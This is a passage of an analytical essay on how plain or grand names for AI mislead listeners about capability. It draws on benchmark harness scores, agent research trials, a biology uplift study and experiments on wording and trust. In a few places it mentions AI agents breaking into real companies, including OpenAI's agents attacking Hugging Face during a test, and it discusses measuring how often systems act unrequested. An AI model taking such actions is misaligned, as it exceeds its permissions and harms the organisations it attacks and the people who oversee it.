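Some people who call AI "matrix multiplication" might say they never meant to predict anything. In that case the phrase makes no prediction to test, but it also gives no reason to feel safe. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that being made of math did not prevent AI from writing poetry or discovering drugs. It asks critics where they draw the line on what AI can do, and how they know. The question is fair, but past successes do not show that AI will succeed at the next task either.

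Calling a model "the average of the internet" leads to a different mistake, which is to assume that it can't produce anything new. Lin describes FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions by pairing a language model with a program that scored its suggestions. AlphaEvolve, a similar system, worked on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Lin attributes the novelty to the search and the scoring as well as the model, and notes that the method works best where a program can check the answers. Expecting little originality was wrong for these systems, though it may be reasonable for a chatbot's first answer to a vague question.

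### Two scores for one model

The same test applies to names and numbers that make AI sound impressive. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

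The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

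| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning set to none, the model in the Provider Adapter still beat the model at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The scores of 99.9 percent for the Provider Adapter and 62.7 percent for the Standard harness are both accurate, but someone who doesn't know which system a score comes from could be off by 37.2 points.

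*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, shows how this happened in the news. The comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference. With the Standard harness for both, the gap is 54.9 points instead of 92.1, so the popular comparison exaggerated Astra's lead, though the lead was still very large. TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, because the harness needs a model to choose the moves.

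ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model works with the features its maker built for it. The relevant score for judging a product's risks is the one from the set-up that customers or attackers would use. That may well be the more capable set-up, which also cost less in the two headline runs, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

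"Human parity" causes a similar problem. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describing the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, taken the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels. The phrase is a fair summary of this result if it includes "on the benchmark". A listener who hears only "human parity" may expect the model to match people at law, nursing or running a company.

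ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do.

### Research without an answer key

Research often requires deciding which question to ask and when to abandon an approach, and no program can score those decisions automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8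 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

They rejected both papers, which received scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, said the agent had made a "huge leap" by concluding that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

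The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished documents. They needed help with only one technical obstacle, a bug in the software that ran them. But one agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. An AI reviewer never recommended accepting their drafts in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

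Listeners would probably expect both good engineering and a publishable answer from an "AI researcher", and neither from "autocomplete". Each name would mislead them about half of the job. A single average would hide this, so anyone applying the test to research should score the engineering and the judgement separately.

Kirgis and colleagues also collected real expectations by having twelve of the study's coauthors predict how the agents would do before seeing any results. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30 percent. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. The coauthors work on AI research, testing or policy and knew the details of the set-up, so their answers do not show how a name affects an ordinary listener's expectations. But the survey is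 a good model for measuring qᵢ, because it recorded expectations before anyone could adjust them to fit the outcome.

Two rejections are too few to show that the 30 percent estimate was wrong. If each paper had an independent 30 percent chance of acceptance, both would be rejected 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so a fault specific to Opus 4.8 or its software is a less likely explanation. They did not test Astra. The results also do not apply to all AI research. Kirgis and colleagues cite other research in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, and they do not know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on that kind of work.

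### Novices in a laboratory

Models also score higher than human experts on some biology tests. Someone who hears that AI is "better than expert virologists" might expect anyone with a chatbot to be able to do an expert's laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests.

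In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group without them. So few people succeeded that the trial cannot rule out a real effect in either direction. The true success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to more than two and a half times the rate without them.

Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger share of people with models than without reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

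Between the trial's second and eighth weeks, the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those who had models became less convinced that the models helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them.

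For this group of users, "expert virologist" would have overstated how much the models helped, though it might still fairly describe how the models answer written questions. As with the doctors in Lin's example, a high score for the model alone did not carry over to a person working with the model in the laboratory. The trial took place between June and August 2025, so it did not measure what a novice could do with the models of 2026.

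### Objections to the test

One objection is that the result depends on who hears the description. A security engineer may hear "next-token predictor" and expect working attack code, while someone who knows autocomplete only from a phone may expect spelling suggestions, so the same name could be accurate for the engineer but mislead the phone user. This is a reason to name the audience when reporting a result. Someone who wants to know whether a phrase misleads a particular group, such as voters or a committee of legislators, should ask people like those in the group. Even experts can disagree, and the predictions that Kirgis and colleagues collected varied substantially.

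The test also covers only tasks that somebody has measured, and these tend to be easy to score. Very easy and very hard tasks distort the results further. No name can overstate a system's ability at a task it always completes, because nobody can expect more than 100 percent success, and no name can understate its ability at a task it always fails. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter cyber exercises on every attempt, so if the test used only those tasks, every name would seem either accurate or understated. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences, which would help, but the test still could not cover systems that nobody has built.

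A success rate also does not measure propensity. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so the results do not show how often the model would attack unasked. Researchers could reuse the formula to test descriptions such as "obedient tool" or "schemer" by letting pᵢ be the share of runs in which a system does something nobody requested, though the rates would depend heavily on the situations they chose. Access is easier to include, because the first step specifies a system's permissions. But a laboratory score does not show how many companies have given a system those permissions, or what else protects their networks.

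The test also can't settle whether a system has a mind, though a system can be dangerous without one. A reader commenting on *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, an essay about phrases of that form, describes a simple program that prints a scream of pain when someone presses a button. The program would score 100 percent at producing screams, but that would give no one a reason to think it suffers. Lin likewise writes that the framework in *Six misconceptions* does not settle whether models understand, have agency or deserve moral consideration.

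A more serious objection is that knowing how a system works may be a better guide to untested cases than its past scores are. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's main claim, which is that if two tasks reduce to one another, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really" doing. One task reduces to another if any machine that does the second can help do the first with little extra work. For example, a phone only lights up pixels, but a person can use those pixels to find the shortest route to a pub. By this standard, "displaying pixels" and "finding routes" can both describe what the phone does, and neither is the real description.

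One comment replies that two tasks rarely reduce to one another exactly. When they match only in part, two descriptions can agree about ordinary cases and disagree about unusual ones. Another comment gives the example of a video game engine that makes scenes look realistically lit by using shortcuts instead of following the physics of light. Someone who thought the engine simulated light would predict most scenes correctly but be wrong about one full of strange reflective materials. People once assumed that a machine would need general strategic thinking to play chess well, but programmers built strong chess programs with methods that were of little use for anything else. Skill at chess was therefore a poor guide to other abilities, as anyone who knew how the programs worked could have predicted.

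The test can accommodate this if researchers use tasks that nobody has tried yet. They could give one group an account of how the system works and another group only its past scores, record both groups' predictions, and then run the new tasks. More accurate predictions from the first group would show that the account is useful. In a similar check, researchers used their knowledge of training statistics to correctly predict that models would do worse on rare ciphers. "Matrix multiplication" would be unlikely to help the first group, because it fits successes and failures equally well.

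Knowing why a system failed can help in the same way. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing sections of the simulation. AISI therefore cautioned against concluding from its score that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version then finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the earlier version could have handled the industrial part, but a forecaster who knew where it had got stuck would have had less reason to expect the next version to fail.

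## Experiments on how names change people's judgements

The capability-equivalence test requires evidence about listeners as well as machines. In several experiments, the wording of a description affected some judgements but not others, and a statistical-sounding name did not always shift judgements in the same direction.

### Ten names for one kind of software

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of names in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, which is about software that makes decisions or helps people make them, for example by ranking job applicants. They preregistered both of their studies, meaning that they recorded their questions and planned analyses before collecting any data. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research.

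The first study had 397 participants, most of them in the United Kingdom. Each person saw one of ten terms and rated it on six properties, from 1 to 5. Nobody received any information about what the system did, so people had only the name to go on. These are the average ratings for six of the terms on three of the properties:

| Term | Competence | Controllability | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
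| Computer | 4.23 | 4.22 | 1.65 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 3.52 | 2.39 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.69 | 1.97 |
| Machine learning | 3.69 | 3.38 | 2.09 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.43 | 1.93 |

People rated a "sophisticated statistical model" as clearly less competent than an "artificial intelligence", but no easier to control. They rated a "computer program" about as competent as an "artificial intelligence" and easier to control. People may therefore find "it's just a program" reassuring because they think they can control a program, and "it's just statistics" reassuring because they expect little of statistics.

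The choice of term explained 18 percent of the variation in competence ratings. The rest came from differences between people who had seen the same term. The choice of term explained more of the variation in familiarity (44 percent) and tangibility, meaning whether people could picture the thing (36 percent), and less of the variation in controllability and human-likeness (14 percent each) and complexity (11 percent). With ten terms and 397 people, chance alone would account for about 2 percent.

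The same participants then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. Here the term had no significant effect. On a scale from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better), the estimated difference between "statistical model" and "artificial intelligence" was −0.007 points (95 percent confidence interval about −0.28 to +0.27). The task mattered far more, with people rating the systems 1.7 points lower for diagnosing mental illness than for identifying faces.

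There are several possible reasons why people thought a statistical model less competent but no worse at the tasks. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to think of every system simply as "not a human", whatever its name. The questions also differed, since several of the competence items were about range, such as whether the system could adapt to changing situations or serve various purposes. Someone might expect a statistical model to be narrow but good at the job it was built for. The analysis also averaged each term's effect over all thirteen tasks, so it would have missed a name that raised expectations for some tasks and lowered them for others.

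### Evaluating workers and assigning work

The second study did find a name whose effect depended on the task. Each of its 622 participants read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer service calls. In the other, a system used data on past breakdowns to assign him a machine part to check in a factory. The story called the decision-maker by one of six terms or "a manager". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well.

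| Decision-maker | Trust, evaluating | Trust, assigning | Fairness, evaluating | Fairness, assigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
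| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

Among the six machine terms, "sophisticated statistical model" received the highest trust and fairness ratings for evaluating Chris and the lowest for assigning him work. People still trusted it more to assign work than to evaluate him, as they did every other system, and they trusted the human manager more than any machine at both jobs.

The paper reports that the statistical term led to higher trust "overall" than "artificial intelligence", which is easy to misread. The figure comes from a regression, a formula that estimates how each factor changes the average rating. Let A be 1 if the system assigns work and 0 if it evaluates workers, and let S be 1 if the story calls it a statistical model and 0 if it calls it an artificial intelligence. For someone with an average interest in technology, the estimate is

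trust = 2.50 + 2.45A + 1.13S − 1.44AS.

The last part, called an interaction, counts only when A and S are both 1. When A is 0, the statistical term adds 1.13 points, so this figure applies only to evaluating workers. When A is 1, the term's effect is 1.13 − 1.44, or −0.31. The average effect across the two jobs, weighted equally, is about +0.41. For "algorithm", the same calculation reduces the reported gain of 0.56 points to about 0.17.

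The gain for evaluating workers is large compared with its margin of error. The loss for assigning work is small, and with fewer than 50 people in each group it could be due to chance. The study therefore establishes that the statistical term helped much more when the job was evaluating workers than when it was assigning work, but it does not establish that the term does harm when the job is assigning work.

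Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that names matter more when people dislike the idea of a machine doing the job. Average trust across the six terms ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 for evaluating workers, but only from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning work. Someone surprised that a machine is evaluating a worker may look for clues about what kind of machine it is, and the name is one of the few available. If Langer and colleagues are right, names might matter a good deal in arguments about AI risk, where many listeners are already uneasy.

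Ratings of a third outcome, procedural justice, which covered such things as consistency, bias and the chance to appeal, did not depend on the term. The researchers also repeated part of an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between an "algorithm" and a human manager for assigning work. They got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the machine significantly less than the manager. The choice of term could therefore have decided whether the experiment seemed to confirm Lee's finding.

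### Human-like descriptions of invented products

Critics of describing AI in human-like language often argue that it makes people trust AI too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 participants. One of its four authors, Emily Bender, co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper and has long criticised such language.

The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two shopping assistants, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. Participants saw all eight pairs and chose which product in each pair to trust. One product in the pair, picked at random, had its human-like description, and the other had its plain one. Some questions asked which product people would trust for themselves, and others asked which would give its users better results.

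People showed no significant overall preference for either style. Across two rounds of the experiment, they chose the product with the human-like description 51.0 percent of the time when thinking of themselves and 50.9 percent when thinking of users in general. This result did not support the usual argument against human-like language, so Bender's known views are unlikely to explain it.

Some products did show an effect. In the first round, people choosing which product they would trust for their own use picked the human-like description 57 percent of the time for recommendation systems and 56 percent for personal assistants, but only 43 percent for drones. The researchers then changed the kind of human-like language used for each product, for example describing assistants as acting rather than thinking. The preference for human-like assistants stayed at 56 percent, but the preference for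 plainly described drones disappeared. When Inie and colleagues combined both rounds, they also found a preference for language that attributed thought to a product, though the second round alone had not shown one. With this many comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so the result for assistants, which appeared twice, is more convincing than the one for drones.

The participants' comments are at least as relevant to the renaming objection. In the plain description of an email assistant called Cameron, the researchers had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One participant wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI". Another chose a legal adviser because it "doesn't use neural networks", when the plain description had only renamed them "weighted networks". These participants thought the product wasn't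 AI, rather than concluding that AI was less worrying than they had thought. Only a few people made this mistake, but calling a system "statistics" to explain it might cause the same misunderstanding.

The design also forced participants to choose between two products. Several said they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less damage. The experiment can therefore detect a preference between two descriptions, but not whether a description makes people more wary of both products.

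### Plain words and loss of control

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to AI risk. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave participants in the United States seven or eight pages of news articles and other explanatory texts about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version that described the systems in human terms, and half read the same material in plainer words. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI (the "Doomsday packet"). The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

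Everyone answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it makes a difference of the size the researchers considered plausible. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

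When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording for twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. The Doomsday packet, by contrast, made people view AI's impact on society less positively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and trust safety testing less (about 37). Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text claims may matter more than its style.

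For loss of control, however, the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. The combined result favoured no effect, but the result for language models alone was inconclusive. The change after people read the Doomsday packet was also inconclusive. If pages of explicit warnings did not clearly change people's answers, the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect the effect of a subtle change of wording. The researchers also used different questions on this subject before and after the reading, always in the same order, which makes small changes harder to interpret.

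The plain texts also kept every alarming fact, including that nobody fully understands the models. People who make the renaming objection use the name as a reason to reject a warning, not just as different wording for it, so the objection may have effects that this comparison could not detect.

### Explaining the machine

People who say "it's just matrix multiplication" often go on to explain how models work. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for. The third presented them as possible companions.

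The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Those who saw the machine video did not give reliably lower ratings than those who saw no video. Most people already gave low ratings for emotions, so the machine video could not have lowered those much. But they gave high ratings for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning, and the machine video did not reliably lower those either.

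People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. If explaining the mechanism reassures people, it may be because the system now seems familiar, rather than because they come to think it has less of a mind.

A second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, measured behaviour. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, such as one which said that people could dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to go along with contradictory answers. Half of these answers had still reached the right conclusion, so wariness did not automatically make people more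 accurate. In ordinary use, though, a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer.

These videos gave different explanations of the system as well as different names for it, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of a name. They do suggest that a mechanical explanation can make people like AI more but rely on it less when the AI contradicts itself.

### From trust to fear and regulation

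None of these experiments measured support for regulation. None compared "statistics" with "AI" and then asked about catastrophic risk either, and there seems to be no published experiment that did. Other surveys have found only correlations between trust and perceived risk, and between trust and support for regulation.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative survey of Americans from 2023. People who trusted AI companies and AI technologies more were less inclined to support restrictions, whether a slowdown or a ban, while those who saw greater risks or trusted the government more were more inclined to. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) studied AI that supports people's decisions. Perceived risk was 0.32 points lower for each extra point of cognitive trust (roughly, confidence that a system is competent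 and reliable) and 0.08 points higher for each extra point of perceived human-likeness. The fullest reported model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

These findings don't establish that calling AI "statistics" makes people trust it more, see less risk in it, and therefore want less regulation. "Trust" means something different at each step, since trusting a system to evaluate Chris's phone calls is not the same as trusting the AI industry. Langer's first study even suggests the opposite effect, because people thought a statistical model less competent, and lower confidence in a system's competence goes with higher perceived risk. The correlations may also have other causes. For example, people who like new technology may both trust AI more and oppose restrictions on it, whatever it is called.

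In experimental work cited by Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko found that presenting automation as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. But their message included a claim about what AI would do, and a name on its own might have a much smaller effect.

The missing link would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could give everyone the same account of a system's abilities, tools and permissions, but call it "AI" for one group and "a statistical model" for another. They could then ask each group how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe and what rules they would support. A third group could read that it is "just statistics", to test whether "just" changes the answers. The main requirement is a large enough sample. If ratings on a seven-point scale typically vary by about 1.3 points from person to person, researchers would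 need roughly 660 people per group for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points. With 45 people per group, about as many as in Langer's second study, they would often miss differences smaller than about 0.8 points.

### What short surveys can miss

A name probably affects people's judgements most when they know nothing else about the system. Langer's participants read a term or a few sentences about a system, and Langer and colleagues expect the name to matter less when people are told more, for instance that the system makes accurate predictions in 95 percent of cases. People who follow the public debate also hear about break-ins, lawsuits and new products, but they may hear the same name hundreds of times. Hou and colleagues measured only the effect of one sitting, and they point out that a small shift could matter if it accumulated or reached millions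 of people.

Members of the public also choose their own metaphors for AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) treats these metaphors as evidence of views that people may find hard to state directly. Lin cites nationally representative research that connects such metaphors with trust and adoption. These studies are observational, so they don't show whether people distrust AI because they think of it as a thief or call it a thief because they already distrust it.

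The age of the evidence also matters. Langer's team collected its data before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when "artificial intelligence" may have made people think more of films than of a product on their phones. Inie's team published in 2024 and used imaginary products. Even Hou's participants had finished by May 2026, before that summer's reports of agents breaking into real companies. Most of the samples came from Prolific, whose users are not typical of the public in age or education. Random assignment makes comparisons within each experiment fair, but it doesn't show that voters or legislators would react the same way.

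Another problem with using these experiments to study perceptions of danger is that Langer and Inie measured trust, which is not the opposite of fear. A person may trust an AI system to book a flight and still fear what a later system could do. Someone else may think AI could never threaten anyone because they distrust every chatbot's answers.

### Calm or careless

People in Langer's first study thought a statistical model was less competent than an artificial intelligence, and a different group trusted the statistical model more to evaluate a worker. If one person had both reactions, the name could affect safety in two ways. They may worry less about the system taking over a company's network because they expect less of it, which is justified if the system is narrow and has no access to the network. They may also check its work less, or let it make decisions that nobody reviews, because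 they trust it more.

Suppose a company uses a system to write 1,000 staff evaluations a month, and 50 of them are wrong. If managers think of the system as an AI and carefully check half of the evaluations at random, about 25 errors get through. If they think of it as a statistical model and check only a tenth, about 45 do. A modest-sounding name could increase harm in this way even if nobody overestimates the system's intelligence. These figures are invented, though, and Langer and colleagues did not measure whether anyone checked a system's output.

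Low expectations could instead make people check a system's output more carefully. A manager who thinks a statistical model is crude may review everything it produces, and would then be safer than a colleague impressed by the words "artificial intelligence". Chen's second experiment gives some support for this, because people who had learned how language models generate text were warier of contradictory answers. But they had watched a video several minutes long, and nobody has tested whether hearing only that AI is "just statistics" makes people more careful.

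## How each side uses names in public debate

Most people who proposed plainer names for AI wanted the public to be warier of it or of the companies that sell it. Others have since used those names to argue that there is no need to fear AI escaping human control. Grander names have an equally mixed history, and people who oppose restrictions on AI use them too.

### Plainer names and the reasons for them

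In November 2019 Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist, suggested replacing "AI" with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. He wanted to avoid what he called the "implicit bias" of the usual term, according to IAI's *AI is not intelligent*. Replying on an Italian mailing list, Giacomo (2019) objected that "learning" still describes something humans do, and that the systems are ordinary software with bugs. He kept the acronym but expanded it as "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences".

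In March 2022, Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced that the center would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". In *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker 2022), she argues that these terms replace careful descriptions that would let an average person understand the technology. She blames company marketing for their spread, and says vague language also suits governments that want cheap surveillance. She cites interviews by the FrameWorks Institute, a research group, in which people treated predictive algorithms as a kind of divination and seemed not to realize that somebody had built them. Her staff noticed that most of the misconceptions came down to people not knowing what AI is and assuming it is smarter than they are.

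Tucker set out four rules for replacing the terms. Her examples, slightly shortened, are:

| Rule | Usual wording | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the technology and how it works | Face recognition uses AI | Tech companies use huge data sets to train algorithms to match images of faces |
| Point out what companies or governments keep secret | Employers use AI to analyze workers' emotions | Employers use software advertised as able to label emotions, and its makers keep the method secret |
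| Name the company | States use AI to verify the identities of people claiming benefits | States contract with ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching algorithm |
| Attribute actions to people, never to the technology | Machine learning | Machine training |

Most of these replacements are longer and more informative than the original. "Matrix multiplication" breaks the first rule because it applies equally to a face-matching program and a chatbot.

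The fourth rule works less well when a system does something nobody asked for. A reporter who followed it strictly would write that OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That wording assigns responsibility to the company, but readers might think its employees had decided to attack, when its agents had done so during a test. The reporter could instead say who built and ran the agents and what the agents did.

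Tucker does mention superintelligence. She considers the threat of people losing control over their lives real, but attributes it to corporate greed and political power, not to machines that rival human intelligence. In 2022 she said that no computer was yet capable of anything similar to human intelligence. That claim is about capability, so it needs to be rechecked as systems change, whatever people call them.

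The science fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed "applied statistics" as a name for AI in an interview. According to Gruber (2023), who quotes it on his blog, Chiang's reason was that careless shorthand leads even experts to see sparks of sentience where there are none. Chiang thought that a different phrase in the 1950s might have spared people much confusion. In a longer excerpt posted by Grimmett, he calls it "genuinely amazing" that such results can come from a statistical analysis of text. He denies that this makes the tools intelligent, but he does not use the name to belittle what they produce.

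The phrase "mathy maths" began as a joking replacement for "an AI" and "the AIs". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host a podcast on which they read out and mock claims about AI, and they grew tired of those expressions while working through an essay by a Google vice president. In *"Can Machines Learn To Behave?" Part 2*, Bender and Hanna (2022) agreed to say "mathy-math" instead, a phrase Bender credits to Hanna. They decided to reserve it for neural networks and not use it for older, rule-based programs. The podcast's stated purpose, according to 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna*, is to deflate hype and draw attention to real harms.

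Bender has since given other reasons, including a political one. In *Calling All Mad Scientists*, Bender (2025) tells researchers that every time they describe statistical modelling as "AI", they lend credibility to Elon Musk and DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting project. This objection would apply even if "AI" described the work perfectly.

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) are mainly concerned with accuracy. They argue that human-like terms oversell products and hide the people responsible for them. They recommend describing what people use a system for, and saying what it is "good for" rather than "good at". That works for a product with a known purpose, but a safety tester also needs to describe abilities that no customer wants, such as breaking into a network. Bender and Inie also hold that even flawless performance of a task associated with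 intelligence would not make a system intelligent. On that view, an unintelligent system could still do any of these tasks, so calling a system unintelligent doesn't show that it is safe.

Many of these critics want more regulation. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji 2026), two lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group, warn that human-like language lets big technology companies control the debate over regulating their products. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) similarly recommends plainer language in policy to keep attention on developers and the institutions that use their systems. Andreessen, by contrast, used a plain name to argue that restricting AI means restricting math. People therefore use the same kind of description to support opposite policies, depending on what they add to it.

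### What happens when others borrow a phrase

Lin describes how a phrase with a limited meaning becomes a general theory of AI when people repeat it without its context. The best-known case is "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper that criticized the size of language models, the origins of their training data and the harm that human-like text can do. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was one part of that criticism. The paper's title begins "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", yet people now use the phrase to suggest that there is little to fear. Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web as an analogy with data compression, and others similarly turned it into an account of everything a model does.

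Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022 that he was a "stochastic parrot", "and so r u". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, interprets this as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined his company's claims. The joke also makes the same point as Amodei's reply to Andreessen about brains and math.

*Never mind the botlickers, 'AI' is just normal technology* (2025), a column in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, adopts the names "Salami" and "mathy maths" and uses the idea behind them as a premise. It says that nobody thinks an image generator is sentient because it arranges pixels in interesting ways, and asks why anyone should regard language models as more than "maths and datasets" for arranging words. It adds that a picture of a bird cannot fly. The column treats talk of existential risk as part of Silicon Valley's marketing, and asks readers to focus less on it and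 more on present harms such as biased algorithms.

Hanna's phrase had replaced a noun that she and Bender disliked, but the column uses it to support a claim about what such machines can never be. The bird comparison may be a reasonable argument about understanding, but it does not apply to danger. A computer will run working malicious code whether a person or a model wrote it. The column does not call the technology harmless, and it argues for understanding AI so that people can regulate it better.

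The podcast's own newsletter has also used the phrase against a warning. In December 2025, it published *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney 2025) after Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that a super-intelligent AI might replace humans in controlling the planet. The article connects this warning with math only in its headline. Its main objections concern a Senate committee report that predicted automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. Muldowney complains that the committee's staff used ChatGPT for the analysis, did not speak to workers facing displacement, and relied on estimates from Amodei, Musk and the consultancy McKinsey. These criticisms are specific and checkable, but they do not bear on whether AI could escape human control. On that question, Muldowney says mainly that Sanders listens to people with "vested industry interests".

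One reason for this change of target is that Bender and Hanna, in KQED's summary, see AI's promoters and those who warn of doom as two sides of the same coin. If a warning of extinction is a form of hype, a phrase invented to mock hype fits it too. But someone first has to show that the warning exaggerates what AI can do, and using the phrase doesn't show this.

### The Dartmouth proposal and "wishful mnemonics"

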